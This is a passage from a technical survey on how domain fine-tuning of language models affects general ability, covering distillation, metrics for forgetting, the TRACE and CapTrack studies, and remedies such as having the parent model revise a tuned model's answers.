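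*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the combined RL stage with on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model, called the student, writes its own answer to a problem. A specialist, called the teacher, then gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. With several specialists, training lowers

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(p ‖ pᵢ),

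where p is the student, pᵢ is specialist i, and wᵢ is the weight its developers give it. In preference tuning, KL divergence keeps a model close to its parent, but here it pulls the student towards the specialists. The problem of proportions also returns, since someone has to choose the weights.

DeepSeek used more than ten teacher models and compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Comparing probabilities only for the token the student generated required fewer resources, but often made training unstable.

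*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built from twelve specialists, gives the main argument for training the student on answers it writes itself. Suppose the lawyer's model is extracting dates and writes "1 July" for the delivery date instead of "1 June". If it has trained only on correct lists written by a teacher, it has had no examples of how to continue after such a mistake. When it trains on its own answers, the teacher also guides what it writes after the mistake. The same argument counts against DeepSeek's earlier use of specialist-written examples, although the RL that followed did train the model on its own answers.

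DeepSeek says that distillation practically avoids the losses that often come with merging weights or with combined RL. Its main evaluations compare the finished model with competitors and compare the model's reasoning modes with each other. These results show that the pipeline can produce a strong model, but they don't show that another way of joining the specialists would have been worse. Testing that would require joining the same specialists by each method, with similar computing power, and comparing the results with each specialist's score in its own domain.

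Other developers change the model that the student starts from. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters whose developers first gave it general SFT, trained specialists from that version, and then distilled them back into it, so the student starts with the general abilities it needs to keep. *InfiX-V1* (2026) instead merges several SFT models by combining their weights, and uses the result as the student for its RL specialists. Merging takes little compute but can fail badly, as with the merged copies that scored 0.0 on MATH. Further training could repair the damage.

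*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) compares five specialists built from one model that handles text and images. Each does best in its own domain and worse than the others elsewhere. The two strongest overall, one for reading text in images and one for operating software through its screen, had SFT on several domains before specialised RL, while the other three trained only on their own domain. This suggests that broad SFT makes a specialist less narrow, but the specialists' domains also differ, and practice at reading images or screens may be more useful in other domains.

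Distillation also requires a lot of computing resources. The team behind Solar Open 2 had twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each, too many to keep on its processors together, so it loaded them one at a time. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a less demanding method, in which each specialist answers a few hundred problems from its own domain. The method drops faulty answers, records statistics about the inputs to each layer of the network, and calculates the combined model's weights by solving linear equations. This avoids a further round of training, but any method that sets weights directly doesn't train the combined model on its own mistakes.

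### IndustryLLM

*IndustryLLM* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Multimodal and Industrial AI Team, shows that the loss of general capability from specialisation can be hard to measure even in a well-documented case. The model interprets requests from industrial buyers in China, who may type just "16674" to mean GB/T 16674, a national standard for flanged bolts.

Alibaba continued pretraining a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters before SFT. The pool of text had about 40 billion tokens of industrial text and 60 billion of general text, which was included to limit forgetting. For most of this training, the ratio of industrial to general text was 4:6, which the team had chosen after nine trial runs on a much smaller model. In the final phase, the ratio was 2:8, with extra mathematics, code and logic.

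The industrial text helped with the target task. After the same SFT, the model with continued pretraining extracted 14.8% of buyers' requests without error, compared with 11.9% for the model without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 2.1 to 3.9 points. On multiple-choice questions about buyers' requirements, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.9%.

The evidence on general ability is much weaker. In one test, the team trained three copies of a four-billion-parameter model on 10 billion industrial and 15 billion general tokens, and changed only the style of the industrial text:

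| Industrial text | IndustryBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 54.6 | 63.51 |
| Rewritten in one style | 57.2 | 62.56 |
| Rewritten in many styles | 58.8 | 63.77 |

IndustryBench is the team's own test of industrial knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The comparison includes no MMLU-Pro score for the model before training, so it can show only that varied rewriting did no worse than the original documents. It cannot establish the team's conclusion that varied rewriting fully preserved general performance. Each version also had only one run, so a difference of a quarter of a point means little.

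The team also ran 13 general benchmarks on the full-size model to compare two sets of SFT answers. With filtered answers from a stronger model, the score on HumanEval-Plus, an extended version of HumanEval, rose from 83.5 to 92.1, while the IFEval score fell slightly from 91.1 to 90.6. Both versions had the same starting point, so the comparison shows the effect of better answers, not of the industrial training.

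Published scores for Alibaba's own general-purpose version of the Qwen model cover 11 of the benchmarks. IndustryLLM scored lower on nine of these, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where it scored 78.3 against 84.2. Part of the difference may be due to forgetting, but it may also come from the general-purpose version's different post-training or from different test settings, so the team presents these scores only as context.

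The developers acknowledge that they did not run the same general tests on the original model and on the model after each stage of training. They also did not match computing power between the two sets of SFT answers, and they tested their data methods only on small models. Without those comparisons, readers cannot tell whether 60% general text was enough to prevent forgetting, or more than the model needed.

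## How retained general performance is measured

To measure how much general ability a model has lost through tuning, researchers have to give the original and tuned versions the same general tests under the same conditions. IndustryLLM's developers did not do this. Even when researchers have both sets of results, those results can look like no change, a small loss or a severe one, depending on how they calculate the change.

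### Three ways to count a change

Let a₀ be the parent's score on a test and a₁ the tuned model's score. Then

absolute change = a₁ − a₀,

relative change = (a₁ − a₀) / a₀.

The Olmo model's IFEval score fell from 61.7 to 54.0, a loss of 7.7 points, or 12.5%. The mathematics copy's tool-use score fell by fewer points, from 25.3 to 19.8, but that 5.5-point loss was a larger share of its starting score, at 21.7%.

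The third way is to compare the two models' answers one question at a time. F is the share of all questions that the parent got right and the tuned model got wrong, and G is the share that the parent got wrong and the tuned model got right. The absolute change is G − F, so gains can cancel out losses.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before tuning and 700 after it, but not the same 700:

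| | Right after tuning | Wrong after tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before tuning | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| Wrong before tuning | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The absolute and relative changes are both zero, but F, which is counted per question, is 8%. The model kept 620 of its 700 correct answers, or 88.6%.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that such losses matter because facts are not interchangeable. Learning the name of one American president does not make up for forgetting another. The argument is weaker for skills. If the 1,000 questions are all sums of the same kind, a model that gets a different 700 right than before has probably not lost any skill at arithmetic.

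Real results can look similar to the invented ones. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 256 medical exam questions and then gave it four tests of science, common sense and arithmetic. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. They also tuned a smaller model to classify the stance of Chinese social media posts. At one training setting, its average accuracy on the same four tests fell by only 3.0 points, but it got wrong 17.8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and its score on one of the tests fell by nearly 20 points.

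Counting changed answers question by question also helps show whether a change in the average could be due to chance. If 160 of 1,000 answers changed, the standard error of the net change is about √160 / 1,000, or 1.3 percentage points. A fall of less than about 2.5 points could then easily come from the choice of questions.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some correct answers are guesses, and a lucky guess that later turns into a wrong one looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. Out of every k guesses, one is right and k − 1 are wrong. The number of wrong answers therefore reveals the number of lucky ones:

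share of lucky answers = (1 − a) / (k − 1).

A loss by pure chance requires a lucky answer before tuning and a wrong answer after it. The formula multiplies the two shares and subtracts the product from the observed losses:

F_chance = (1 − a₀) / (k − 1) · (1 − a₁),

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0).

If the questions in the invented example have four options, the 300 wrong answers imply about 100 lucky ones, so the model knew about 600 answers. Losses by chance come to 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. The corrected loss is 5%, and the same correction reduces the gains to 5%. (The paper's own illustration, a fall from 80% to 70% with four options, gives a corrected loss of about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

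The correction may be too small, because it treats the outcomes before and after tuning as unrelated, whereas a model is likely to guess at the same questions both times. Suppose tuning changes nothing, and the model gets the same 600 questions right each time but picks randomly on the other 400. Of the 100 questions it first gets right by chance, it will get about 75 wrong the next time. Chance would then explain a loss of 7.5%, nearly all of the 8%. If the model makes the same guesses every time, chance explains none of the loss. Testing the untuned parent twice and counting the answers that change would show which case is closer to the truth. This control would be useful for Harmon's experiments, in which the models generated answers with some randomness.

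The researchers note that a corrected loss can also mean that the usual prompt no longer elicits knowledge the model still has. Even a perfect correction therefore would not show that the knowledge is gone.

### TRACE and the trouble with averages

General capability covers many tests, so researchers also have to combine scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, introduced a benchmark for models that learn one task after another. They tuned five chat models on eight tasks in sequence, with 5,000 examples of each. The tasks included science questions, summaries of council meetings, Chinese and German texts, Python code and arithmetic. After task t, the change in general ability is

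ΔG_t = (1/M) Σᵢ (G_t,ᵢ − G_0,ᵢ),

where M is the number of general tests, G_0,ᵢ is the original model's score on test i, and G_t,ᵢ is its score after task t. Two further formulas have the same form. For N tests of instruction following and L tests of safety, they are

ΔI_t = (1/N) Σᵢ (I_t,ᵢ − I_0,ᵢ),

ΔS_t = (1/L) Σᵢ (S_t,ᵢ − S_0,ᵢ).

These are the general scores of two Llama-2 chat models before and after full tuning on all eight tasks:

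| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.6 → 46.4 | 54.6 → 41.9 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 26.1 → 3.5 | 43.1 → 2.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 40.2 → 30.1 | 49.7 → 19.5 |
| TyDiQA (questions in several languages) | 23.5 → 33.2 | 27.7 → 32.3 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 70.6 → 77.9 | 81.5 → 82.1 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 76.2 → 76.5 | 78.2 → 77.2 |
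| Average change | −2.6 | −13.3 |

The smaller model's average fell by only 2.6 points, although it had lost most of its ability to solve arithmetic problems. Gains in reading and in other languages hid the loss. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which tuning a Qwen model on medical questions lowered its GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%. Across that study's 14 combinations of model and tuning data, more scores rose than fell, so an average is a poor way to detect such collapses.

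One remedy is to stop gains from cancelling losses. *InstructReplay* (2026) counts every gain as zero before averaging, and also reports the largest single decline. For the smaller Llama model, this gives an average loss of 5.5 points and a largest loss of 22.6, which describes what happened much better. But because this method ignores gains, it will always show some forgetting, even if nothing has really changed, since some scores will fall by chance. Some researchers combine losses and gains in a single number, such as the Transferability Index, which compares the change on other tasks with the gain on the tuned one.

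TRACE used win rates to approximate changes in instruction following and safety, instead of calculating differences between scores. GPT-4 compared the tuned model's answers with the original model's. In one instruction-following comparison, the tuned model won 12% of the time, tied 30% and lost 58%, a clear decline. Most safety comparisons were ties. The safety test had only 178 prompts, all related to hateful speech, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of harm.

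TRACE also compared ways of limiting the losses, with mixed results. Relative to full tuning, LoRA reduced the larger Llama model's average loss to 7.8 points but increased the smaller model's to 7.0. Mixing in earlier examples and general ones from LIMA reduced the larger model's average loss to 9.3 points, but both models still scored about 3 on GSM8K.

Adding reasoning steps to the training answers seemed to help more. With GPT-4's explanations added to all eight tasks, the smaller model scored 12.7 points higher on GSM8K than after ordinary tuning. However, the model tuned with explanations saw only 500 examples per task, and the gain appears to be measured against the ordinary version trained on 5,000, so less training may explain part of the advantage.

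### How CapTrack divides a model's behaviour

TRACE mostly measures whether answers are correct. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, a framework published in March 2026, count as forgetting any systematic change that makes a model less able, less useful by default or less reliable at carrying out instructions. They divide behaviour into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Examples of tests |
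|---|---|---|
| CAN: what the model can do when prompted well | Knowledge, reasoning, use of a supplied text, faithfulness to evidence, and robustness to rewording, new subjects and other languages | MMLU-Pro, competition mathematics, arithmetic in ten languages |
| WILL: what it does by default | Whether it answers or refuses, how much it covers, and the length and style of its answers | Harmful requests, open-ended questions |
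| HOW: how well it follows a protocol | Instructions, output formats, tools, earlier turns of a conversation, long inputs and citations | IFEval, tool calls, answers in a fixed JSON format |

The same questions can serve more than one group. GSM8K measures whether a model can do arithmetic, whether it refuses harmless requests, and whether it can put its answer into JSON. For the lawyer's contract, the equivalent measures are whether the model can find the dates, gives all of them without being asked again, and returns them in the format the firm's software requires.

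CapTrack uses 52 measures and 28 existing benchmarks, some of them modified. Its developers had a model reword some questions to test robustness. To test how models respond when information is missing, they took long passages that ended in a question and cut off the last 100 tokens.

All results are relative changes from the parent, in five bands:

| Band | Relative change |
|---|---|
| None | Better than −1% |
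| Minor | −1% to −5% |
| Moderate | −5% to −10% |
| Major | −10% to −20% |
| Catastrophic | Worse than −20% |

### CapTrack's results for legal and medical tuning

Thede and colleagues tuned seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 80 billion parameters: three from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, two Llama models and two of Google's Gemma 3 models. They tuned each one separately on legal and on medical data. The SFT sets had 60,000 examples, half of them general, and the preference sets for DPO had 126,000, about 60% of them general. Because so much of the data was general, the study tests ordinary specialisation, in which developers already try to limit forgetting, rather than tuning on a single task.

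The largest Qwen model shows why the researchers wanted a broader measure. After legal tuning, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed that loss. The tuning also brought little visible benefit, as the model's score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, changed by less than 1% under every tuning method. The researchers point out that public benchmarks may only partly match what the tuning was meant to achieve.

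The families differed a great deal. These are the relative changes after SFT on the legal mix, averaged over the models in each family:

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | Little change | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Coverage of relevant information | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
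| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

The losses in knowledge and skills came mainly from mathematics and code. Multilingual robustness fell by as much as 29.4% in the Llama models but hardly changed in Gemma. In multi-turn conversations, Llama's score fell by 16.6% and Gemma's by 10.2%, because the models more often stopped following earlier instructions. Models in every family still formatted citations correctly but cited the right sources less often. Citation accuracy fell more in smaller models, but size had no consistent effect on the other measures.

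DPO changed the models much less than SFT, and applying it after SFT reversed some of the damage. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage went from 14.1% below the parent model's level to 4.8% above it. But DPO alone made the Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests, even though the tuning was for legal work.

In the main runs, DPO and SFT used different data and learning rates, so Thede and colleagues ran a matched comparison with the same number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size. The average change in general performance was −12.66% for SFT and about −2.7% for DPO. This is good evidence that the training method matters, and not just the subject of the data. It doesn't show that DPO improves performance in the domain as much as SFT with less loss of general performance, because the same learning rate can produce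 different amounts of learning under the two methods. In the main runs, however, they chose the learning rates to make performance in the domain comparable, and DPO still reduced general performance less.

In tests on the medium-sized models, replacing the legal mix with an equal amount of Tulu 3, a general post-training collection, brought no consistent benefit. Models trained on Tulu 3 handled reworded questions better and covered more in their answers than those trained on the legal mix, but they lost slightly more in mathematics and reasoning and became worse at refusing unsafe requests. Half of the legal SFT mix was already general, so this comparison alone might understate the effect of legal data, but removing the general half also gave mixed results. General data evidently doesn't protect every ability, which is a reason for caution about mixes such as IndustryLLM's.

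Averaging a tuned model's weights with those of its parent model reduced both forgetting and the gains in legal work, and increasing the parent's share of the average strengthened both effects. With LoRA, training fewer added weights also preserved more general ability but taught the model less law. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, other merging methods and other LoRA learning rates produced the same trade-off. Developers can therefore use these methods to adjust the balance between general ability and legal skill, but the methods did not eliminate the trade-off.

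### Starting scores that distort the result

Relative change exaggerates losses from a low starting score. A fall from 90 to 86 (−4.4%) would count as minor in CapTrack, while a fall from 15 to 11 (−26.7%) would count as catastrophic. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that their measure makes models with higher starting scores look more stable, which could account for some of the differences between model families. Relative change can also inflate gains from a low starting score. After medical SFT, the smallest Gemma model's accuracy on a test about cause and effect in medical texts rose by 349.8%, which is possible only if it started below about 22%.

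Absolute change has the opposite problem, because a model with a low starting score cannot drop far. On a four-option test, Harmon's formulas imply that a model that scores 30% can answer only about 6.7% of the questions without guessing. Even if it lost all of that ability, its score would drop by only five points, to the 25% expected from guessing. Readers can avoid both errors if a study gives the starting score next to the change.

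A test can also miss a loss of ability if its questions are easy for the parent model, because the tuned model may still answer them correctly. A stable score on such a test rules out a collapse like the one from 93.0% to 1.1%, but not a moderate loss on harder problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) describes a similar problem in comparisons between models. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and their scores no longer differ by a statistically reliable amount.

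### Answers that a program cannot read

Automatic scoring requires a program to find the model's answer, and tuning can change where or how the model writes it. One of TRACE's tasks, FOMC, was to classify statements about monetary policy. The smaller Llama model scored 73.5% on FOMC just after training on it. Three tasks later, just after training on science questions, it scored 0%. After the next task, arithmetic, it scored 59.5% without any further training on FOMC.

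All five models showed the same pattern on monetary policy classification. Each scored 3% or less after training on the science questions, then between 36% and 75% after training on the next task, arithmetic. Guessing among the permitted labels would have scored far more than 3%, so the models were probably answering in the format they had just learned for the science questions. Arithmetic training is very unlikely to have retaught them the classification task. Testing them only after the science stage would have made it look as if they had completely forgotten it.

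Harmon and colleagues found the same problem in models trained on code. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model might answer and then write code, which sometimes contained the answer. Other models gave a number when the options were numbers but the prompt asked for a letter. The amount of forgetting the researchers measured depended heavily on the prompt and on how they extracted answers. Adding solved examples to the prompt removed much of the apparent loss in the code models.

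An unreadable answer is still a failure if a firm's software cannot use it, so researchers should count such answers separately rather than discard them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) did this in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, when they tuned models to reason in Greek. Their prompts asked for a final line in a set format, and they reported how often that line was missing.

The same study shows how much scores can vary by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the run that scored 68.7, 41% of the answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. They calculated that, with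 this much variation, reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 training runs per method.

Three runs of one configuration are too few to show how common such swings are, but they are a reason for caution about any small loss measured after a single training run. CapTrack tested every tuned model three times, which does not show how a second training run would have turned out. Its averages are more reliable than its results for individual models because they draw on several separately trained models.

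### Model judges and changes of style

Some qualities, such as whether an answer covers the important points, have no simple automatic test, so researchers use another model to judge them. CapTrack uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge for 14 of its 52 measures. As a precaution, Thede and colleagues have the judge assess one narrow question at a time, such as whether the source text supports a single claim, and they don't tell it which model wrote the answer. They also compared ten judge models and found that the relative changes had an average standard deviation across judges of only 1.1 percentage points.

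This is small compared with the largest losses, but it slightly exceeds the 1% fall at which CapTrack's minor band begins, so a different judge could move a result near that threshold into or out of that band. Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right, since they may share the same biases. Comparing the tuned model with its parent cancels out a judge's strictness if it is equally strict with both, but not its preference for long answers if tuning has made the answers shorter. In the experiment by Raghavendra's team, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned copy's arithmetic even though it was worse, which shows how far a judgement of quality can depart from correctness.

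A change of style, such as shorter answers, is not necessarily a loss. Gemma's 39.3% drop in answer length counts as catastrophic in CapTrack's bands, but a law firm may have wanted shorter answers. Thede and colleagues accept that such changes can be good or bad depending on the use, and found that models whose default behaviour changed greatly often kept their underlying abilities. But their averages combine changes of style with losses of skill, so the average change of −12.66% for SFT does not mean that the models got an eighth fewer questions right.

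Scores on the passages with the missing question are even harder to interpret. Gemma's score fell by 54.9% after legal SFT because the models more often refused to respond. CapTrack's measure rewards an attempt to respond, which can be a sensible request for the missing question or an invented answer. A lawyer who had accidentally cut off the end of a prompt would probably prefer a refusal to an invented answer.

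## What models lose when they are tuned on one domain

Models tuned on one domain can lose a good deal of general ability. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 such models with the instruction-tuned Qwen and Gemma models they were built from. Of the 19, eight specialise in mathematics, eight in code and three in estimating the nutritional content of meals.

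Scores in the tuned domains rose sharply, while general scores fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Tuned for | Test | Parent | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems (AIME 2024) | 11.3 | 56.0 |
| | IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| | Labelling the answer in the question's language (MGSM) | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Code | Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1 | 55.5 |
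| | IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| | Questions in a conversation about a text (CoQA) | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| | Reasoning about plans (ACPBench) | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | Average error on English meals (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 |
| | Replying in the language of the request | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| | Recognising that a request is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

The two general tests for nutrition models raise the average loss. Without them, it is about 23.7 points, which is still large. In relative terms, IFEval scores fell by 26% in the mathematics models and 40% in the code models. CapTrack's models, whose legal SFT data was half general-purpose, lost 2.1% to 13.5% in instruction following.

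The nutrition models probably lost abilities that they did not need for their training data. Tang and colleagues trained them on 40,000 English descriptions of meals. Each prompt included instructions to reply in the language of the description and, if the text was not about food, to point this out and set every value to zero. Because every example described a meal in English, a model could ignore both instructions and still match the reference answers. After tuning, the models replied in English to almost everything. In the paper's illustration, a tuned model assigns a carbohydrate value to "Hello, world!".

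The scoring may somewhat undercount the parent models' failures. A program marked a reply as a failure if it contained "contributes about" or a close variant, the usual wording of the training answers, so a parent model that invented an estimate in other words would have passed. The tuned models' failures are more certain because their replies contained this wording.

### How much of the loss comes from narrowness

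The comparison shows what happens to specialised models in practice, but it isn't a controlled test of narrow data. Sixteen of the 19 tuned models were public, and their developers used different data and training recipes. Tang and colleagues trained the other three, all nutrition models, but did not train matching copies on broader data. A controlled test would tune copies of one parent model on equal amounts of narrow and varied data, with everything else the same.

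The style of the training data could also explain part of the loss. Most of the mathematics and code models were trained on long worked reasoning. On CoQA, where a short answer is enough, the code models wrote about 13,000 tokens on average. Responses this long can reach the length limit or become repetitive. But on MathIF, which combines mathematics with formatting rules, only 3.73% of the tuned models' responses were unusable for such reasons, too few to explain the losses on that test.

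Narrow tuning does not always do this much damage. *TARS* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model for text and images, tuned to identify species in narrow groups such as squirrels, damselflies and birds. SFT lowered its score on MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, from 77.5 to between 75.5 and 76.5, and further RL hardly changed the score. But MMBench is multiple-choice, so it could miss the kind of damage that Tang and colleagues found in languages and formats.

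### Requests that need both kinds of ability

Sending specialised requests to the tuned model and all others to its parent does not avoid these losses when a single request requires the abilities of both. For example, if the law firm's extraction model receives a French lease and an instruction to list its dates in French, the task requires both the model's new skill at extraction and its parent's command of French.

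*More Than Catastrophic Forgetting* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private loan in China at 10% interest. The law caps such interest at four times a market rate of 3.6%, so the limit is 14.4% and the loan is legal. To work this out, a model has to recall the rule, multiply, and compare the result with 10%. A general chat model can do the arithmetic but may not know the rule, while a model tuned on legal questions tends to recite the rule without working out the answer.

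Liu and colleagues tuned a chat model with LoRA on about 20,000 questions and answers about legal articles. They then tested it on legal questions that also required reasoning or calculation. In the reasoning test, the model chose between two options and justified its choice. Its accuracy on this test fell from 88.4% to 68.3%, even though its answers to ordinary legal questions became much closer to the reference answers.

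Preventing forgetting did not improve the model's results on calculation questions. One method, DAS, limits changes to the parts of the network that matter most for general ability. With DAS, reasoning accuracy stayed at 88.4%, and word overlap with the reference answers on ordinary legal questions rose from 7.8 to 26.8. On the calculation questions, however, overlap was 5.9, slightly below the untuned model's 6.9. The model kept its reasoning ability and learned about the articles, but it did not combine them to answer the calculation questions.

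Word overlap is a poor measure of calculation, because a model that quotes the right article but gets the sum wrong can still score fairly well. Liu and colleagues saw tuned models make both recitation and calculation errors. Their method adds an attention mechanism to LoRA so that the added weights can respond to earlier text. It raised reasoning accuracy to 87.4%, but scored 19.2 on calculation, slightly below the 19.7 of ordinary LoRA.

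MathIF measures mathematical reasoning and instruction following separately. Each of its 420 problems comes with conditions that a program can check, such as using only lowercase letters. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), which introduced the test, reports that both SFT and RL aimed at reasoning often make models worse at meeting such conditions. Tang and colleagues found the same with their eight mathematics models. Correct answers rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the share of responses that met every condition fell from 50.1% to 21.3%.

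In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1 and answer only in lowercase. The parent model wrote in lowercase but miscalculated, giving −8x + 3. The tuned model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but used capital letters. Neither response met both requirements. Across the models, tuning for mathematics lowered the share of responses that were both correct and properly formatted from 21.1% to 15.1%.

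### Letting the parent write the final answer

Tang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no further training. The tuned model answers the request, then the parent receives the request, that answer and fixed instructions, and writes the final response. The instructions for mathematics and code are to return the tuned model's answer unchanged unless the parent finds a definite error or an unmet requirement, and then to change as little as possible. In the polynomial example, the parent kept the tuned model's working and rewrote it in lowercase.

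To measure how well this works, they define a recovery rate,

R = (s_combined − min(s_parent, s_tuned)) / |s_parent − s_tuned| × 100%,

where each s is a score on the same test. A rate of 0% means that the combination does no better than the weaker of the two models, and 100% means that it matches the stronger one. On AIME 2024, the combination scored 53.8, so it recovered 42.5 of the 44.7 points between parent and tuned model, or about 95%. (For errors, where lower is better, the researchers subtract the result from 100%.) On average, the method kept 92.0% of the gains from tuning and recovered 94.2% of the general losses.

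Like a relative change, a recovery rate can exaggerate small differences, but the gaps between parent and tuned model here were mostly large.

The method also did better than choosing between the two models. The researchers compared it with an ideal selector that always picked the better of the parent's answer and the tuned model's. These are the shares of responses that were correct and met every formatting condition:

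| Test | Parent | Tuned model | Better of the two answers | Parent revises tuned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with conditions | 21.1% | 15.1% | 27.2% | 30.7% |
| Code with exactly three comment lines | 6.4% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 20.7% |

No selector could beat the ideal one, so the last column must include answers that neither model produced alone. Even so, more than two-thirds of the responses failed. Some parent models with 7 billion parameters often returned only the final number, which broke conditions about wording or layout.

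Having a model revise its own answers is not enough. The nutrition parents' average error on English meals stayed high, at 36.6, after they did this, and the tuned models recognised only 17.9% of non-food requests. The combination of the two had an error of 18.4 and recognised 98.0% of non-food requests. Averaging the two models' token probabilities also worked poorly, because the tuned models assigned such high probability to "contributes" that it was often chosen anyway.

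Tang and colleagues also give a theoretical bound for requests outside the tuned domain. They treat the parent as weighing up which domain a request belongs to, and measure error as the KL divergence between the ideal answers and a model's answers. Suppose the tuned model's answer never reduces the parent's probability for any domain by more than a fraction ρ. Then

error_combined − error_parent ≤ −log(1 − ρ).

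If ρ is 0.1, the added error is at most 0.105. The bound assumes that an irrelevant answer hardly affects the parent. Whether this is true is the main thing a user would want to know, and it has to be established by experiment. Experiments on the nutrition models mostly confirmed it.

This method requires two model calls for every request. For mathematics and code, the second call added at most 13% to the number of tokens generated, because the tuned model's responses were already long. The nutrition models wrote short answers, so the parent's revision of an English meal estimate was about twice as long as the original. The method compares less favourably with using the parent alone, which could answer a simple reading question in a few words. Under this method, the user first waits for a code model to write about 10,000 tokens on the question.

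The model that gives the final answer does not have to be the base model that was tuned. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average error of 17.4 on English meals, and a tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had 16.5. When Gemini received the small model's answers as input, its error fell to 14.1.

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that needs training in advance but no second full answer. It trains one network to produce a small corrective add-on for each tuned model, based on how the model's internal activity differs from its parent's. The repaired models had 93.4% of their parents' average general score and 99.5% of the tuned models' score in their own domains. The first figure can't be compared with a recovery rate, because a tuned model that had lost only 10% of its parent's general score would already be at 90% before any repair.

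### Uneven losses across subjects

Tuning on mathematics might be expected to do least harm to closely related subjects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, found otherwise. They tuned three instruction-tuned models on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and tested them on MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects before and after. These are the changes in nine of the subjects:

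| Subject | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −11.97% | −9.80% | −9.29% |
| Physics | −5.70% | −5.24% | −0.54% |
| Chemistry | −5.39% | −6.36% | −0.62% |
| Computer science | −0.97% | −4.88% | −3.66% |
| Law | −3.72% | −0.19% | −1.73% |
| Mathematics | −0.89% | −2.89% | +1.41% |
| Biology | −0.42% | +1.53% | −0.56% |
| History | −0.26% | +0.26% | −0.79% |
| Business | −0.12% | −4.43% | −1.27% |

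Engineering scores fell most in all three models, although engineering relies heavily on mathematics. Two of the models did worse even on the mathematics questions. Most subjects have only several hundred questions, so changes of about a point may be due to chance, but the drop in engineering is too large and too consistent to be chance.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that tuning mostly affects subjects that rely on the same internal features as the training data. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that each tend to represent one concept. They put solved LIMO problems into the prompt and recorded the 100 features that changed most. In the Qwen model, 57 of these were also among the 100 that changed most after tuning. They then scored each subject by how strongly it involved the selected features, and this score correlated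 with the size of the later change in performance, with a coefficient above 0.7.

The method predicts the size of a change but not its direction. The correlation may look stronger than it would across all subjects, because Zhang and colleagues calculated it using only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. Still, the prediction helped in choosing extra data. The researchers added 220 examples to LIMO, split in different proportions between engineering and law. A larger share of engineering examples clearly improved performance in engineering, while a larger share of law examples brought only marginal gains in law, where the Qwen model had lost almost nothing.

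A model can get worse even in the domain it was tuned on. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that UltraMedical, a medically tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than its general-purpose counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. A hospital that judged the model only by its medical exam scores could miss this.

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, found that a Qwen model for mathematics did about 80% worse than a medical one on a medical test, while the medical model did about 23% worse than the mathematics model on mathematics. These figures compare two specialists, so they don't show how much either model lost in tuning.

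### Refusals, honesty and other trained conduct

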